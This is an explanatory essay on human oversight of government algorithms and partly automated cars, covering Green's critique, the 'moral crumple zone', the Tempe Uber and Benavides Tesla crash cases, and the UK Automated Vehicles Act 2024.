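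### Green's argument against relying on oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. Some restrict only decisions made "solely" by a machine, so an agency can avoid the restriction by having an official approve every decision. Others require officials to have discretion to depart from the algorithm. Seven call for "meaningful" oversight without defining the term precisely.

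Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies assume they can. Police in London judged three times as many matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct as actually were. American judges do override algorithms that estimate a defendant's risk, but often to detain people the algorithm recommended releasing. Because the police overrode too rarely and the judges too often, encouraging more overrides would not fix both problems.

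He then argues that ineffective oversight is worse than useless because it can allow faulty systems into use. A legislature that distrusts an algorithm might reject it or demand a better one. If a law requires an official to check each decision, the same legislature may approve the algorithm, believing that the official will catch its errors.

In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score when sentencing as long as they exercised their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve decisions only by changing some of them, so a court cannot praise its accuracy and also insist that it makes no difference.

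He proposes that agencies justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before using the algorithm.

### Testing oversight and contesting slow errors

An agency can test oversight before relying on it, which is a good reply to Green. His own proposal depends on such tests, so the reply limits his conclusion more than it contradicts it. He also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Having people commit to a first judgement can also improve oversight.

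A useful test needs many errors, however. If reviewers catch all of $n$ planted errors, the data are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate of up to about

$$\frac{3}{n}.$$

To show that its reviewers miss fewer than 5% of errors, an agency needs to plant about 60 errors and have the reviewers catch all of them. If real errors occur once in 1,000 cases, a test at that rate would take 60,000 cases. The agency can shorten the test by planting errors more often, but reviewers who see errors more often will probably watch more closely than they would in ordinary work.

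Another reply is that many algorithmic errors unfold slowly enough for someone to correct them later. A person who loses a benefit can appeal, and an official can review the documents without having to decide in seconds. Article 26 supports such appeals by requiring deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Green answers that appeals put the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to complain. A late correction also helps someone who has spent a night in jail much less than someone waiting for a refund.

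These replies make a good case for oversight of some office decisions, if the agency has tested it and pays for appeals. They do not help with a car that fails without an alert, and they do not answer Green's further objection that even perfect error-checking cannot justify an algorithm whose purpose is unjust.

### The moral crumple zone

Oversight requirements also affect who gets blamed. Green describes how Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, the companies behind the technology blamed the human operators, and the detective was disciplined. The investigators had checked too little, but police leaders had chosen to use a system that, by the chief's account, was wrong 96% of the time.

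Madeleine Clare Elish, whose 2019 work Green cites, calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her analogy, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it, even though the operator had only limited control over the system. Her examples include Air France 447.

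She claims that blame may fall mainly on the nearest person, and that this person may have had little control. The first part can be true without the second. A driver who causes a crash by swerving across two lanes also gets the blame, but deserves it because they had control of the car. Two well-known cases involving automated cars show how far each part of her claim is true.

### The prosecution of the Tempe operator

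Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, and the company soon settled with members of the victim's family. In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the car's operator for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

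Criminal blame fell only on the operator, the nearest human, as Elish's account would predict. The claim that she had little control is less accurate, because she could have watched the road, and an attentive person would probably have had time to brake.

But she did not control the conditions that made her attention so important. Uber decided to put her in the car alone and to switch off or delay the car's emergency braking. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate safety management as a contributing factor.

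Criminal law is poorly suited to dividing blame like this. A prosecutor has to prove a crime against a particular defendant, which is much easier with a video of one person looking down than with engineering and staffing decisions made by many people. Because the operator pleaded guilty, no trial examined how much those decisions had contributed.

### The Benavides verdict against Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. He bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Claims Journal, 2026). The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

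In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible for the fatal crash and Tesla 33%. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that the jury thought Tesla's design and rollout of Autopilot helped enable McGee's inattention.

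Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. That share was 33% of the total, so the jury must have valued their losses at about $129 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, so Tesla owed about $243 million in all. Tesla had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial.

Tesla asked the court to set the verdict aside. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused, writing that the trial evidence "more than supported" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Claims Journal reported that Tesla was expected to appeal, so the award may still change.

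The jury assigned most of the fault to McGee, who had far more control than Elish's term implies, but it also held Tesla partly responsible. Blame therefore does not always fall only on the nearest human. The case is unusual because the victims were bystanders. According to Marquette University Law School, most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the drivers. In most US states, a person mainly at fault for their own injury cannot recover damages, so a driver found 67% responsible would have received nothing from Tesla.

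### Warned drivers and foreseeable inattention

Tesla argued that McGee was solely to blame, that no Level 2 system could have prevented the crash, and that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed. Manufacturers generally argue that a driver who has been told to supervise, and has agreed to, remains responsible. A carmaker cannot stop someone from reaching for a phone, and people do the same in cars with no automation. If companies had to pay whenever a driver ignored a clear warning, careful owners would bear part of the cost through higher prices, and careless ones would have less reason to change.

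Designers must plan for foreseeable inattention, much as makers of power saws fit guards even though the manual tells users to keep their fingers away from the blade. Article 14 likewise requires oversight to reduce risks under "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as intended use. Carmakers can foresee inattention because field studies have shown that drivers become less attentive as they get used to automation, and explicit instructions did not prevent crashes in the test-track experiment.

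Foreseeability alone is too broad a test, however. Carmakers can also foresee that people will text while driving manually, and few would hold them responsible for it. A better test is whether the feature makes inattention more likely and whether the company failed to use a practical way to reduce it. Ford's easily reset timer seems to do poorly on this test because Euro NCAP's requirements showed that stricter monitoring was feasible. A driver who deliberately defeats a well-designed monitoring system has a much weaker claim against the maker.

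A jury can accept some of both arguments by dividing the fault, as it did in *Benavides*. The size of the company's share affects what it has reason to fix. If a safeguard costs $k$ and would prevent losses of $\Delta L$, and the company pays a share $s$ of those losses, it saves money by adding the safeguard only if

$$s\,\Delta L > k.$$

A company that pays 33% of the losses from crashes recovers the cost of the safeguard only if it prevents about three times that cost in harm. If the company pays none of the losses, its only incentives to add the safeguard are its reputation and fear of regulators. In *Benavides*, punitive damages more than made up for the losses Tesla didn't have to cover, bringing its total to almost twice the estimated losses. But punitive damages are rare, and most crashes never reach a jury.

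### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

Legislators can decide in advance who is responsible while a car drives itself, instead of dividing fault after each crash. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* does this for Great Britain. The person who could take the controls while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged becomes a "user-in-charge", who is not criminally liable for the way the car drives. Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that responsibility passes primarily to the company behind the authorised system, for example the manufacturer. The user remains liable as a driver in other respects, such as making sure that the car is insured.

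Under an earlier statute, from 2018, the insurer pays the victim when an automated car causes a crash while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim therefore doesn't have to prove a software defect before being compensated.

The user's immunity has exceptions. The most important one for overrides is that a user who is asked to take over, and has not done so by the end of the period allowed, becomes responsible for the driving again. That period is therefore a legal deadline as well as a safety margin. If it were ten seconds, the minimum wait in UN Regulation 157, the lognormal curve used earlier suggests that about 0.2% of drivers, and about 1.2% of older drivers who had been reading, would respond too late. They would be legally responsible for a car they were not yet controlling. A longer period would protect more of them, if the car can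 drive safely until the period ends.

The scheme is not fully in operation. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, CMS expects full implementation, including the authorisation of self-driving cars, in the second half of 2027. Until then, no private owner can rely on the immunity. The government consulted until 9 September 2026 on ten draft safety principles, which are intended to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The rules on permits for automated passenger services have applied since 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*.

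The immunity would not have helped the Tempe operator or McGee, because it covers only cars authorised to drive themselves without a person monitoring them. A Level 2 driver in Britain will still be responsible for everything the car does. The Act affects these drivers mainly through its rules on advertising. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* reports that new regulations will restrict how companies can market driver assistance from 7 January 2027, so that buyers do not mistake it for self-driving. This could help owners who misunderstand what their car can do, but not those who know they should be watching the road and look at their phones anyway.
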